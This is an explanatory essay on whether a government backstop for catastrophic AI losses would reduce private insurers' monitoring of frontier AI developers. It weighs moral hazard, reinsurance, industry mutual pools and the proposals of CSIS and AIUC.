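# Would a Public Backstop for AI Losses Crowd Out Private Insurers' Monitoring of Developers?

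## What insurers' monitoring and a public backstop are

A public backstop for AI losses is a government promise to pay part of the losses that AI systems cause, above a set amount. The government can make this promise to insurers or to the firms they insure. Governments have made such promises for nuclear accidents and terrorism, and some insurers and policy researchers now propose one for AI. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report with co-authors from insurers, AI companies and universities, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) expect private markets to cope with AI catastrophes that cause losses into the low tens of billions of dollars. They regard losses above roughly $50 billion as nearly impossible to insure without the state.

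Suppose a carrier (a private company that insures firms) insures a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The policy covers the developer's legal liability to other people, and the government has promised to pay any part of a loss above $500 million. The carrier could send testers to probe the developer's models, charge more after a careless release, or make cover depend on certain safeguards. Monitoring here means any work an insurer does to learn about a client's risk and reduce it. Some argue that the carrier will monitor less because the worst losses now fall on taxpayers. Others argue that no carrier would have sold the policy without the government's promise, so the promise makes any monitoring possible. Sceptics of both views doubt that carriers monitor much in the first place.

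### How a policy divides a loss

A liability policy divides a loss among different parties in a fixed order. The developer pays the first part, called the retention. The carrier pays the rest, up to the policy limit. Carriers also buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, which covers part of a large claim. In the hypothetical example below, the policy covers losses between $20 million and $500 million, and the carrier has reinsured everything above $200 million.

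| Who pays | Slice of the loss | Loss of $100 million | Loss of $400 million | Loss of $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | First $20 million | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Carrier | $20 million to $200 million | $80 million | $180 million | $180 million |
| Reinsurer | $200 million to $500 million | None | $200 million | $300 million |
| State | Above $500 million | None | None | $1.5 billion |

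The carrier owes $180 million whether the loss is $400 million or $2 billion. It might owe the same without the state backstop, since every policy has a limit. The remaining $1.5 billion would then fall on the developer until its money ran out, and after that on the victims. A scheme can also include coinsurance, which makes the carrier bear a share of the loss above the retention. With 20 percent coinsurance above $500 million, the carrier would owe a further $300 million on the $2 billion loss.

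All of this assumes that the developer is legally liable, which is far from certain. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents settle who must pay when an AI agent does harm, and that both the developer and the firm that deploys a model shape its behaviour. Weil and Arnold (2025) warn in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance is unlikely to make companies bear the costs of their harms where liability does not. An insurer that expects no successful lawsuits has little reason to monitor developers, with or without a backstop.

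### How an insurer can discipline a client

Insurers have commercial reasons to make their clients safer. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue describe some of these reasons in a Cato Institute summary of their 2012 article *Outsourcing Regulation*. Once a client has paid its premium, every covered loss the client avoids saves the insurer money. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can also require it, lower the premium by more than the precaution costs, and win customers from its rivals. Baker and Swedloff (2013), in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, add that an insurer has to pay if its advice fails and a covered loss follows, whereas a consultant has to pay only if the client proves negligence.

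An insurer's bluntest tool is refusing to cover a developer. It makes that choice in underwriting, the work of deciding whether to insure a risk, at what price and on what terms. Refusal matters to developers because many business customers will not deal with an uninsured supplier. But it rewards safety only if the insurer can tell good risks from bad ones. An insurer that can't has to refuse whole classes of business, as some now do by adding clauses, called exclusions, that remove AI losses from a policy.

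Risk-based pricing is a finer tool, because a discount for a precaution gives the client a figure to weigh against its cost. To set the discount, the insurer must know how often losses occur, how large they are, and how far the precaution changes either. Insurers usually learn this from past claims, which they often pool through industry bureaus. AI offers few claims, and those few quickly become outdated. Trout and colleagues say the length of tasks that AI agents can finish unaided doubles about every four months, and they propose test results as a partial substitute for loss history. Insurers that cannot model a technology's risks cannot effectively reward good behaviour, according to Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. But Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that even a crude premium based on company size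 and scale of deployment rises with the client's activity, and so discourages excessive activity even where the insurer cannot judge how careful the client is.

A deductible, a common kind of retention, works by leaving some of the client's own money at stake, so the insurer needs to know less about the client's engineering. The insurer still needs loss data to estimate how many claims will fall below the deductible. It also has to judge how large the deductible must be to matter to the client, since $20 million may not matter to a company that raises billions.

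Inspection and safety conditions demand the most expertise. Nuclear insurers inspect power plants, pollution insurers send engineers to landfills, and motor insurers track driving electronically. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites an American study in which safer drivers were more likely to accept tracking, and tracking then made them 30 percent safer still. The nearest equivalent for a frontier developer is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The insurer needs people who understand such models well enough to interpret the results, and it then has to know which safeguards to require in the contract. Cyber insurers agreed on several, including multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), only after long experience of claims.

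After a loss, the insurer investigates. It can refuse to pay if the client misstated its practices or broke the policy's terms, which gives clients a reason to be truthful when they apply. Investigators of an AI incident need technical logs and someone able to read them. Trout and colleagues observe that an insurer could not enforce an exclusion for failures of an upstream AI model without such logs. Insurers also learn much of what they know from claims work. The Closed Claims Project, for example, used insurers' files on anaesthesia malpractice to develop new safety measures.

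That project overlaps with safety research, the tool with the most widely shared benefits. Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to study the fire hazards of electrical equipment, and motor insurers later paid for crash tests. Rival insurers also benefit from this research, so an insurer with a few AI clients has little reason to fund it alone.

Some of what insurers do lowers their costs without making anyone safer. Trout's 2026 essay describes cyber insurers supplying lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This reduces the risk of liability, but the client learns less about how to prevent the next breach.

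### Moral hazard and the net regulatory effect

Insurance gives clients less reason to take care because someone else will bear the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout, who has since joined an AI insurance start-up, uses "regulatory effect" to mean the benefit from insurers' efforts to counter moral hazard or otherwise reduce losses. There is a *net* regulatory effect when those efforts more than offset the moral hazard, so that insurance brings the client's care and level of activity closer to the efficient level than markets, liability and self-interest would alone.

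Care is efficient when a further dollar of precaution would save society exactly a dollar of expected harm. Write c* for that level and c₀ for the client's care without insurance. Let m be the care lost to moral hazard and r the care gained through the insurer's efforts. Care with insurance is then

c₁ = c₀ − m + r.

If c₀ is below c*, insurance helps when r is greater than m, unless care then exceeds c* by at least as much as c₀ fell short of it. If an insurer inspects its clients, r is probably above zero, but the clients may still be no safer than they would be uninsured.

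The room for improvement depends on how far c₀ lies below c*. Trout gives several reasons to think the gap is wide among frontier developers. A company with $10 billion cannot lose more than $10 billion, so its owners have no more financial reason to prevent a $100 billion catastrophe than a $10 billion one. Developers are also racing for market share, and each would rather let its competitors pay for safety research that benefits them all. Trout adds that the founders of young technology companies tend to be overconfident about rare disasters. Insurers' monitoring could therefore achieve more here than in an industry that already takes proper care, though none of this guarantees that insurers will do it.

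A backstop can change both m and r. If the state pays losses that a carrier would otherwise have paid, the carrier has less to lose and r may fall. If it covers losses that the developer would have borne, m may rise even if the carrier behaves as before. Trout compares insurance with no insurance, whereas the dispute over a backstop is about insurance with and without one. A backstop could therefore weaken monitoring and still leave r above m.

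### Three forms of backstop

The state can reinsure carriers, as the US government has done for terrorism since 2002. In the example, the carrier might raise its policy limit from $500 million to $5 billion, pay the developer's whole claim, and recover the part above $500 million from the government. The carrier would write the conditions for the full $5 billion of coverage and investigate the whole claim, but only $500 million of private money would be at risk.

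Under direct indemnity, the private policy still ends at $500 million, and the government promises the developer directly that it will pay liabilities above that. The carrier then has no contract covering the largest losses, so only officials can set safety conditions for covering them. Unless the law also requires private insurance, the developer may buy very little.

In the remaining form, the state stands behind an industry pool. Developers agree to share one another's large losses, perhaps through a mutual (an insurer owned by the firms it insures), and the government pays only once the pool has reached its ceiling. American nuclear power has a version of this, which Trout and colleagues describe as a first layer of about $500 million from insurers, a second of about $13 billion from the industry collectively, and the government above both. The CSIS think-tank paper *The Insurance Industry's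 Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) recommends the same order for AI so that carriers and developers keep a financial stake in prevention. A pool also gives each developer a reason to watch its competitors, because the developer will help pay for their accidents.

The government can ask for something in return for any of these forms of backstop, and Trout and colleagues suggest security requirements, transparency rules or premiums. They also suggest that governments could give insurers summary scores from classified tests of frontier models, such as tests of whether a model helps make biological weapons. No private evaluator could produce these scores, so a backstop could in principle add to what insurers know.

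### What a backstop could crowd out

Crowding out means that public provision makes private provision smaller than it would otherwise be, and crowding in means that it makes private provision larger. In AI insurance, "private provision" covers three separate things. Capital is the money private parties stand to lose. Expertise and data are the staff, risk models, test results and claims records that let an insurer judge a client. Safety conditions are what the client must do to get cover or a lower price.

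Capital is the easiest to count, in premiums and policy limits, but other lines of insurance show that insurers can provide it without closely monitoring their clients. According to CSIS, cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and did so without the means to verify clients' security. Trout's 2026 essay is more hopeful and reports that cyber insurers have recently begun to scan clients' systems continuously, but even by that account, insurers were providing capital well before they began this scrutiny. Insurance for company directors against shareholder lawsuits comes with capital and some expertise but hardly any safety conditions. Baker and Swedloff report that these insurers say they work hard to price by risk, yet give no discounts for specific preventive steps and offer public companies little useful advice on prevention.

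Expertise might also outlast a fall in private capital. Trout and colleagues imagine carriers handling pricing and claims for societal-scale AI risks while governments supply most of the money. Carriers may not do that work well with so little at stake. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, favours compulsory liability insurance because it would put insurers' own capital behind their risk assessments. If Weil is right, a large enough loss of private capital would eventually damage the other two. Researchers would need to see the inspections and contracts to tell whether that had happened, because a count of policies sold after a backstop began could not show it.

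Whether a backstop crowds out private insurers also depends on what they would have done without it. Suppose insurers offer $500 million of cover per developer once a backstop is in place. If they would otherwise have offered $2 billion, the backstop has crowded out $1.5 billion. If they would have offered $50 million, about the most that specialist AI policies provide in 2026, it has crowded in $450 million. The comparison also changes over time, because a market that offers $50 million today might have offered far more in ten years if the state had stayed out.

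Trout and colleagues argue that no government can credibly rule out rescuing critical industries or disaster victims, so it is the insurer of last resort even without a formal backstop. Developers who expect such a rescue already have some of the moral hazard that a formal backstop would create, and they pay nothing for the protection. How much moral hazard a formal backstop would add depends on how firmly developers already expect to be rescued, which is hard for outsiders to observe.

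## The case that a backstop would displace insurers' monitoring

Long before anyone proposed a backstop for AI, economists warned that public catastrophe insurance drives out private insurance. Jaffee and Russell argued in *Terrorism Insurance* (2007) that permanent, subsidised public reinsurance leaves private firms with no incentive to find other ways of spreading catastrophic losses, and all but guarantees that they will never be able to handle the largest ones.

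That argument is about capital, and extending it to the monitoring of AI developers takes several more steps. Insurers that do not bear extreme losses have less reason to hire AI specialists or to model those losses. Without such models, they cannot tell which safeguards would prevent a disaster, so they cannot require the right ones in their policies, and developers lose an outside check on their work.

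No published work appears to make this whole argument about AI. The closest arguments come from people who favour some kind of backstop. Trout and colleagues call the US terrorism scheme a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard, but they still recommend a layered backstop for AI. Weil argues that insurers monitor because their own capital stays exposed, and accepts public money for losses beyond what private capital can cover. The prediction that an AI backstop would weaken monitoring is an inference from these points, and some parts of it are much better supported than others.

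### How free public cover undercuts private reinsurance

Suppose a private reinsurer would charge a carrier $15 million a year to cover a developer's losses between $500 million and $1 billion. If the reinsurer sees a 1 percent chance each year of paying the full $500 million, and otherwise expects to pay nothing, its average payout is $5 million a year. The other $10 million covers expenses, profit, the capital it must hold, and the possibility that 1 percent is too low. The carrier would not pay $15 million if the government offered the same cover for free, or even for $5 million. The government's lower price would not reduce the cost of bearing the risk. In *Federal Terrorism Reinsurance*, Holtz-Eakin (2005), then director of the Congressional Budget Office, testified that public terrorism reinsurance costs about as much as private reinsurance, but that taxpayers bear the cost.

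This step follows from ordinary economics if a private reinsurer would otherwise have offered the cover. That is doubtful for frontier developers in 2026, since specialist AI policies stop at about $50 million. A public layer that started at $500 million might displace nothing in its first year. Jaffee and Russell worried more about later years. After a shock, scarce cover raises prices, and high prices attract new capital. They cite a press report that nine new insurers had moved into Bermuda within six months of the September 11, 2001 attacks. Free public cover holds prices down, which makes entry less attractive. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Terrorism Insurance Market Needs a Fix, Study Finds* (2009), the two economists later concluded that the federal scheme had crowded out private cover for the largest terrorism losses.

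Free public cover could also stifle the market for catastrophe bonds. Investors in such a bond collect high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that frontier developers sponsor such bonds. If the state already covered a developer's largest losses, the developer would have little reason to pay the interest. But the bonds might not have carried much of the risk even without a backstop. Trout and colleagues report that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover and are expensive because investors must put up the full sum in advance.

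A government could displace private insurers even if it tried to start its cover where theirs ends, as CSIS recommends, because nobody knows where that point is and it moves. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer businesses AI cover in the billions by 2030 if the industry cooperates. A legislature that started public cover at $500 million in 2027 might find within a few years that it was competing with private insurers. The Hamilton Project, a Washington economic policy group, has made the same complaint about public policy on catastrophe insurance in general, which it says often begins with reasonable aims but becomes outdated as markets innovate. CSIS also warns that a backstop created before there are loss data would be "authorized in the dark".

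CSIS also argues that the backstop would cost nothing if private insurers turn out to manage AI losses on their own, because it would never pay out. But carriers and reinsurers would plan around the backstop from the day the government promised it. The terrorism scheme had paid no claims by 2005, and Holtz-Eakin still thought it was muting the incentive to reduce risk.

### Why carriers might study extreme losses less

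Weil gives the clearest account of why capital and expertise go together. An insurer that charges too little loses money on claims, and one that charges too much loses the client. Its money stays at risk throughout the policy, so it has reason to keep monitoring the developer and to make further cover depend on fixing problems. Weil's historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, which earned its authority in the decades when it answered to fire insurers, who paid for its mistakes. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, apply similar reasoning to a mutual insurer, which they expect to enforce standards because the developers' own money would be at stake.

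Capital rules strengthen insurers' incentive to monitor. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5 percent confidence, which means planning for a one-in-200-year loss. Trout expects such rules to make insurers look harder at clients with large policies, or at groups of clients who might all claim at once. If the state took over the worst losses, an insurer could presumably satisfy the same rule while knowing less about those losses.

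But an insurer already avoids most of the cost of a disaster because its policy has a limit, so a public backstop above that limit can hardly be why it neglects disasters. The backstop matters only if the insurer would otherwise have raised its limit, or if the backstop also covers losses that the insurer or its reinsurers were already bearing.

Policy limits cap a carrier's loss on each policy, but many claims at once can still add up to an extreme loss. Suppose a carrier has sold $25 million policies to 400 businesses that all rely on the same AI model. No single claim could ruin it, but a fault in the model could bring claims of up to $10 billion. Such shared reliance is plausible, since Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. This carrier has a strong reason to find out how such a fault might arise and to limit how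 many of its clients depend on one model. If the state paid most of the carrier's total AI losses above $1 billion, the carrier would have much less reason to do either. The American terrorism scheme works this way, applying a deductible to each insurer's total losses. A backstop that copied it would therefore threaten carriers' study of shared AI failures more than a promise made directly to a developer would. However, these carriers insure the businesses that use the model and may have no contract with its developer, so what they learned would affect the developer only indirectly, for instance if they charged less to businesses that chose a more reliable model.

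The terrorism scheme is also evidence that public money does not always leave insurers ignorant of a risk. Holtz-Eakin credited it with giving insurers time to improve their models of terrorism losses, and said that nobody knew how much it was reducing precautions. Since 2017 the US Treasury has required all but the smallest insurers in the scheme to estimate each year what an imagined attack would cost. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) calls for a similar exercise for AI. A government can therefore require some of the modelling that insurers might otherwise drop. But an insurer can estimate the cost of an imagined disaster without inspecting any client or judging whether the client's precautions would have prevented it.

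### From lost expertise to weaker safety conditions

Even a carrier that knew little about extreme losses might demand useful safeguards. Weil argues that the precautions against ordinary claims are largely the same as those against catastrophes: protecting models from theft, containing them during testing and deployment, and watching what AI agents do. Weil cites the July 2026 security breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach exposed weakened safeguards and failed containment, and the gravest scenarios would involve the same failures. If Weil is right, a carrier with $500 million at stake would still insist on most of the important safeguards.

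The displacement argument is stronger for precautions that prevent only catastrophes. A safeguard that stops a model from helping someone make a biological weapon may never prevent a small claim. It saves the insurer money only if it prevents a rare disaster, and only up to the insurer's share of the loss. Nobody has measured how many of a frontier developer's important safeguards are of this kind, so the size of the problem is a matter of judgment.

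Developers would also lose less if the government did the checking itself. Jaffee and Russell doubted that it would, because they thought governments, though likely to know more than private firms about the probability of an attack, were unlikely to develop the expertise in reducing losses that gives private insurers an edge. That doubt applies less to AI, because governments already run classified tests of frontier models. It is unclear whether officials would make public cover depend on the results.

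### Reinsurers as second monitors

A backstop that replaces private reinsurance could also remove reinsurers' scrutiny of carriers. A reinsurer pays part of a carrier's claims, so it has reason to care how the carrier chooses its clients and what it demands of them. It also deals with many carriers, so it can notice when their policies depend on the same AI model. Trout and colleagues would like reinsurers to track their total exposure to frontier AI, commission catastrophe scenarios, and urge carriers to take safety standards into account, possibly as a minimum requirement for cover. They suggest that reinsurers might also require a structured technical report on an incident before a major claim is settled.

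Reinsurers have leverage over what insurers cover. When most reinsurance contracts came up for renewal in January 2002, reinsurers dropped terrorism cover, and carriers then felt compelled to exclude terrorism from their own policies (Rhee 2013, *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act*). CSIS sees the wording of reinsurance contracts as one of the places where the private sector is now deciding what American businesses can do with AI.

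A government that replaced the reinsurers could use the same leverage, but under the terrorism scheme it does not. The Treasury pays according to a statutory formula and charges carriers no premium in advance, so it does not need to compare their underwriting. An AI backstop designed the same way would replace sceptical reinsurers with a formula.

It is much less clear how much scrutiny would disappear. Trout and colleagues describe what reinsurers should do about AI, and most of it is not yet routine. The events of 2002 are evidence that reinsurers can force carriers out of a market, but that takes far less skill than making carriers better at supervising their clients. In AI insurance, too, reinsurers may have been encouraging exclusions more than inspections.

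### The information in private prices

When insurers price premiums by risk, careless developers pay more. Weil adds that insurers charge more where a risk is hard to assess, so the premium would work as a tax on opacity, and a developer could lower it by opening its systems to evaluation. If every developer pays the same public charge, that charge gives them no incentive to be more careful or more open.

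Governments could vary their charges by risk, but they rarely have. Jaffee and Russell found that governments backing terrorism insurance typically did not price by risk, and that the United States charged nothing in advance. European schemes charged because European Union rules would have treated free reinsurance as an illegal subsidy, but their prices did not reflect risk either. Jaffee and Russell also thought it unlikely that a government would let classified intelligence determine premiums. Governments might be similarly reluctant to base premiums on secret test results for AI models. The Cato Institute's *Rethinking Disaster Policy* offers a political explanation: a government that cannot refuse generous disaster aid is unlikely to run an insurance programme that strongly encourages risk management.

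Governments could avoid this problem. Jaffee and Russell suggest that the government auction its reinsurance, so that carriers' bids set the price. They would prefer that it instead lend insurers money after a disaster, at a market rate. Carriers would then eventually bear the whole loss, and would keep their reasons to price and monitor it. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that developers pay the government a fee based on a survey of experts, including the developers themselves. The survey would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that prove more common than the respondents predicted and is meant to make honesty the best strategy. No government has tried either the survey or the loans for AI, so the objection applies to the free or flat-rate schemes that governments have tended to create.

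Private premiums have limits of their own as a measure of risk. Weil concedes that the most extreme risks would hardly affect them, since an insurer, like a developer, cannot lose more than it has. The information a backstop could displace therefore concerns losses above today's policy limits that private capital could still cover. Premiums are also usually confidential, so regulators and the public would learn little from them unless the law required disclosure, as Weil recommends.

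### Why the loss might last

If a backstop did displace insurers' expertise, that expertise might not return quickly after the backstop ended. Underwriters learn on the job, and carriers that had stayed out of the market for ten years because of the backstop would have few people able to interpret a red-teaming report. They would then look unready to cover large AI losses, which would give the government a reason to continue the backstop.

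The speed of AI progress weakens part of this argument, because claims data quickly become outdated. A carrier that entered the market in 2037 would lose little by not having records from 2027. Experienced staff and working relationships with developers would be harder to replace. This is still conjecture, and the improvement in terrorism modelling that Holtz-Eakin described counts against it.

The politics of ending a subsidy are better documented. Rhee, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, says Congress created the terrorism scheme in 2002 to run until 2005, then extended it twice after lobbying by insurers and other businesses. Lehrer (2010), in *Catastrophe Funds and Reinsurance FAQ*, observes that insurers with large catastrophe exposure and relatively little private reinsurance tend to favour a bigger government role, while companies that sell reinsurance, or buy more of it,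 tend to favour a smaller one. Lehrer's paper also comes from the free-market side, but the pattern fits each group's interests. It suggests that a backstop that shrank private reinsurance would also shrink the group most likely to oppose renewing the backstop.

Jaffee and Russell argue that the prospect of a lasting threat makes it more important for the subsidy to be temporary, because private firms will eventually need their own ways of bearing the risk. They therefore want the law to set an end date. But a reinsurer will invest in AI expertise before that date only if it believes the government will end the subsidy on schedule.

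## The case that a backstop would bring insurers in

Supporters of a backstop think most carriers will not insure frontier developers while the worst-case loss has no known limit, and so will not monitor them. They argue that if the state took the losses that could ruin a carrier, carriers could afford to cover the smaller ones and would monitor the developers they insured. They therefore doubt the displacement argument's assumption that carriers would eventually cover developers' large losses on their own and study those losses in order to do so.

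### Why the worst case keeps carriers away

Insurers use a nine-part test called the Berliner framework to judge whether they can cover a new kind of risk. According to CSIS, generative AI fails three parts outright: the largest possible loss, the frequency of losses, and the gap between what the client knows and what the insurer can find out. CSIS expects a backstop to solve the problem of the largest possible loss, and expects insurers to then raise the limits on specialist AI policies, which now reach a maximum of about $50 million.

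Insurers are in more danger from many policies paying out at once, as in the earlier example of 400 businesses relying on one AI model, than from a single large claim. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million.

Suppose the carrier in that example can afford to lose $1 billion in a single event. A fault in the model might hit every client, so the carrier can safely sell only 40 policies of $25 million each. If the state agreed to pay the carrier's total AI losses above $1 billion, the carrier could sell 400, and would have reason to check 400 businesses for the faults that cause ordinary claims. The backstop would multiply the cover by ten without bringing in any capital, because the private money at risk is $1 billion either way. It would bring in capital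 only if the carrier would otherwise have sold fewer than 40 policies, or none, which is what supporters expect of most carriers.

A backstop promised directly to a developer, rather than to its insurer, would not reduce the insurer's own worst-case loss. It might still help bring insurers in if developers and their investors see little point in private cover that falls far short of the possible loss. Trout and colleagues report that electric utilities refused to invest in nuclear plants until insurance limited their exposure to a catastrophe.

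Private insurers may be unable to cover some AI risks on any terms. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, policy add-ons and exclusions, and classified one group of threats as outside conventional private insurance. But CSIS cites the insurance-law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI are exaggerated or unwarranted. They expect a dedicated AI insurance market to grow as cyber insurance did. If they are right, a backstop would mostly attract insurers that would have entered the market anyway.

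Supporters' case also depends on insurers monitoring the developers they cover, and some specialist insurers already check the businesses they insure. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) insures only clients that meet its safety standard, with outside evaluations every quarter. Underwriters at the insurer Beazley ask structured questions about AI governance before they offer cover. But these insurers are checking businesses that build or use AI products, which are easier to assess than a frontier developer. Not every insurer that bears AI risk looks into it, either. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in older policies that do not price it, and they suspect that many of the managers responsible have never asked about it.

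### The tower of carriers, developers and the state

Trout and colleagues published their proposal in July 2026. Trout and three co-authors work for AIUC, a start-up that Fortune (2025) describes as selling insurance, audits and certification for AI agents. Other co-authors come from the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, the RAND Corporation, Anthropic and OpenAI. Insurers and brokers would gain from a larger market, and developers from more cover. Only Trout endorses every claim in the proposal.

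Some of the report's figures should be read with the same caution. AIUC estimates that poor insurance could cost the United States $200 billion of economic output over a decade. It got that number by changing one input, a score for national readiness, in an International Monetary Fund forecast of AI's benefits, without access to the Fund's full model.

Most of the report concerns ordinary losses. A short, explicitly preliminary final part arranges several sources of money in layers, which insurers call a tower. Conventional insurers pay first and also help with pricing, sales and claims. Frontier developers then cover one another through a not-for-profit mutual, investors in catastrophe bonds take a little more of the risk, and the state pays what is left.

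The authors look mainly to the mutual for oversight. They believe that mutuals have the best record of combining private governance with lasting financial protection, because members pay for shared safety research and put pressure on careless fellow members. Because the mutual would have so few clients, it could also do technical work with each one. Dattani and two AIUC colleagues add that members would review one another's incidents. Even these supporters of a backstop expect conventional insurers to lend the mutual expertise but not to supply most of its money.

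A backstop alone might not bring insurers in. Trout argued in 2025 that a specialised insurer for frontier developers is unlikely to form by default, and that the government would have to make developers buy catastrophe cover. If so, much of the monitoring would result from the legal requirement. The backstop would make that requirement workable, since developers cannot comply if no insurer will sell them the cover.

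Insurers would also want to know in advance who will be liable. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed that frontier developers alone should be liable for harm from AI catastrophes and near-catastrophes, up to a fixed cap, whether or not they were careless. Insurers could then concentrate on predicting accidents and spend less time guessing which company a court would blame. An essay in Lawfare instead proposes making all frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that the responsible company cannot pay for. The proposal is modeled on state guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers pay a failed insurer's claims. Developers would then have reason to watch one another, as they would in an industry pool.

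### A backstop prepared now and activated later

Gregory Allen's paper for CSIS, published in September 2026, proposes that Congress prepare a backstop but delay it until better information exists. The government would first set up a national database of AI incidents, and state insurance commissioners would use filings they already hold to identify which AI losses insurers refuse to cover. Congress could then decide whether a backstop is needed and how large it should be. Coverage would be layered as it is for nuclear accidents, with federal money as the top layer, and the industry would pay its share through charges collected after a disaster.

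In the AIUC report, $500 million is the first layer of American nuclear cover, and "low tens of billions" is the estimate of what private markets could bear. CSIS says the report sketches an AI scheme with roughly $500 million of private retention and an industry pool in the low tens of billions, but the report does not propose those figures. Its diagram of the AI tower has a note that the proportions are illustrative. Allen thinks the exact figures matter less than the order of the layers. But the size of the carriers' share matters a great deal for monitoring, and neither CSIS nor AIUC has worked it out.

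Allen also leaves some doubt about who would receive the federal money. The paper recommends nuclear-style layers, but elsewhere describes the same backstop as reinsurance like that in the terrorism scheme. The difference matters because reinsurance would let carriers write larger policies, while direct payments to developers would not.

The law would have to define an AI catastrophe before one happened. CSIS wants it to specify which failures of an AI model count, how large the combined losses must be, and which official certifies the event. It cites as a warning the drug maker Merck's $1.4 billion dispute with insurers, settled only in January 2024, over whether a war exclusion applied to the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. Unlike a nuclear accident, which happens at a known place, a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated businesses. If insurers cannot tell which losses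 the government will pay, they will price their cover as though it might not pay, and the backstop will bring in fewer of them.

Delaying the backstop would weaken its supporters' own argument, because carriers are unlikely to expand their cover in response to a backstop that Congress has drafted but not enacted. Trout and colleagues think it would be a mistake to wait until losses appear. Congress might also learn less from waiting than CSIS hopes. Records of wrong medical codes and fraudulent invoices would show how often small failures happen, but little about the chance of a catastrophe. The map of losses that insurers refuse to cover would be more useful, since it would show where private cover stops. Allen doesn't say how to judge when the information is good enough.

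According to CSIS, the most serious obstacle is that insurers cannot see how their clients use AI, and a backstop would not change that. To address it, CSIS proposes licensing independent organisations that check AI systems against safety standards. The non-profit Fathom developed this idea and sponsored the CSIS project, and Fathom's Bri Treece co-wrote the AIUC report. The two proposals are therefore weaker evidence of a wide consensus than two unconnected proposals would be.

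Passing such a check can also bring legal protection, which may leave insurers with less to do. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025), which Ball wrote while a Fathom fellow, proposes shielding certified developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Developers who can't be sued over misuse don't need insurance against those lawsuits, so insurers would have no financial stake in preventing misuse. Trout and colleagues warn against replacing liability insurance with blanket immunity for certified companies. By contrast, Eastland reports that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, and more liability should increase demand for insurance.

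### Charity hazard

Another argument for a backstop is that taxpayers are already exposed. People who expect the government to help after a disaster may take less care beforehand, a problem known as charity hazard. For example, a household that counts on disaster relief may skip flood insurance. Trout and colleagues think AI companies may expect similar help because the economy depends on them so heavily. By one estimate they cite, the leading AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch.

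Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year of an AI disaster that leaves $20 billion of losses after private money has run out. The expected cost is $200 million a year. If the government would pay 60 percent of the time without any formal scheme, taxpayers already carry $120 million of that and receive nothing for it. A promise to pay every time would cost them another $80 million a year. Write p for the yearly chance of the disaster, L for the unpaid loss, and g for the chance of a rescue without a scheme. The fee at which taxpayers break even is

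(1 − g) × p × L.

Any fee above $80 million would leave taxpayers better off in this example, as long as the promise did not make disasters more likely. If a rescue were 90 percent certain, a fee of $20 million would be enough.

Moral hazard also depends on whom the government would rescue. If it would compensate the victims but let the responsible developer go bankrupt, the developer's owners would still lose everything, so the prospect of public money would give them no new reason to be careless. A formal scheme that paid the developer's liabilities might save the company and the owners' stake in it. That could add moral hazard even where the government had always intended to compensate victims.

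### What the state could demand and offer

A government that promises a backstop before a disaster can attach conditions to it. If it waits until afterwards, it has to decide whether to pay for losses from what developers have already done. Trout and colleagues suggest security and transparency rules, along with fees to fund programmes for managing disruption caused by AI. They report that the American nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest net income.

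Trout's 2024 plan for government indemnity would spend the fees on safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and public money would top up their contributions under a rule called quadratic financing. In its standard form, the rule gives a project the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million, including $12 million of public money, whereas a single contribution of $4 million would attract no public money. The rule favours research that several developers value but that each might otherwise leave its rivals to pay for.

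If officials wrote the security requirements and checked compliance themselves, developers might be as careful as they would be under a demanding insurer, while insurers learned very little. For insurers to monitor developers, the law would have to give them or the mutual a part in checking compliance, and leave them bearing enough of the losses to make them do it well.

The government could offer insurers information in return, including the summary scores from classified model tests that Trout and colleagues propose. Insurers increasingly need these scores. Anthropic has restricted access to its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities, so underwriters cannot examine it closely. CSIS cites a June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which concluded that insurers cannot evaluate frontier systems because of such restrictions and because public tests no longer separate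 the best models. A score would help an insurer decide whether to offer cover and what to charge. It would be less useful for advising the developer, because a summary leaves out how the model failed. The government could also share scores without offering a backstop, so they support the case for one only if officials would not otherwise release them.

### Whether the terms would hold

The main objection is that a subsidy is hard to make conditional once it has been given. Developers and insurers would lobby for lower fees and looser rules. Officials would also hesitate to withdraw cover from a careless developer, because that might leave the victims of its next accident unpaid.

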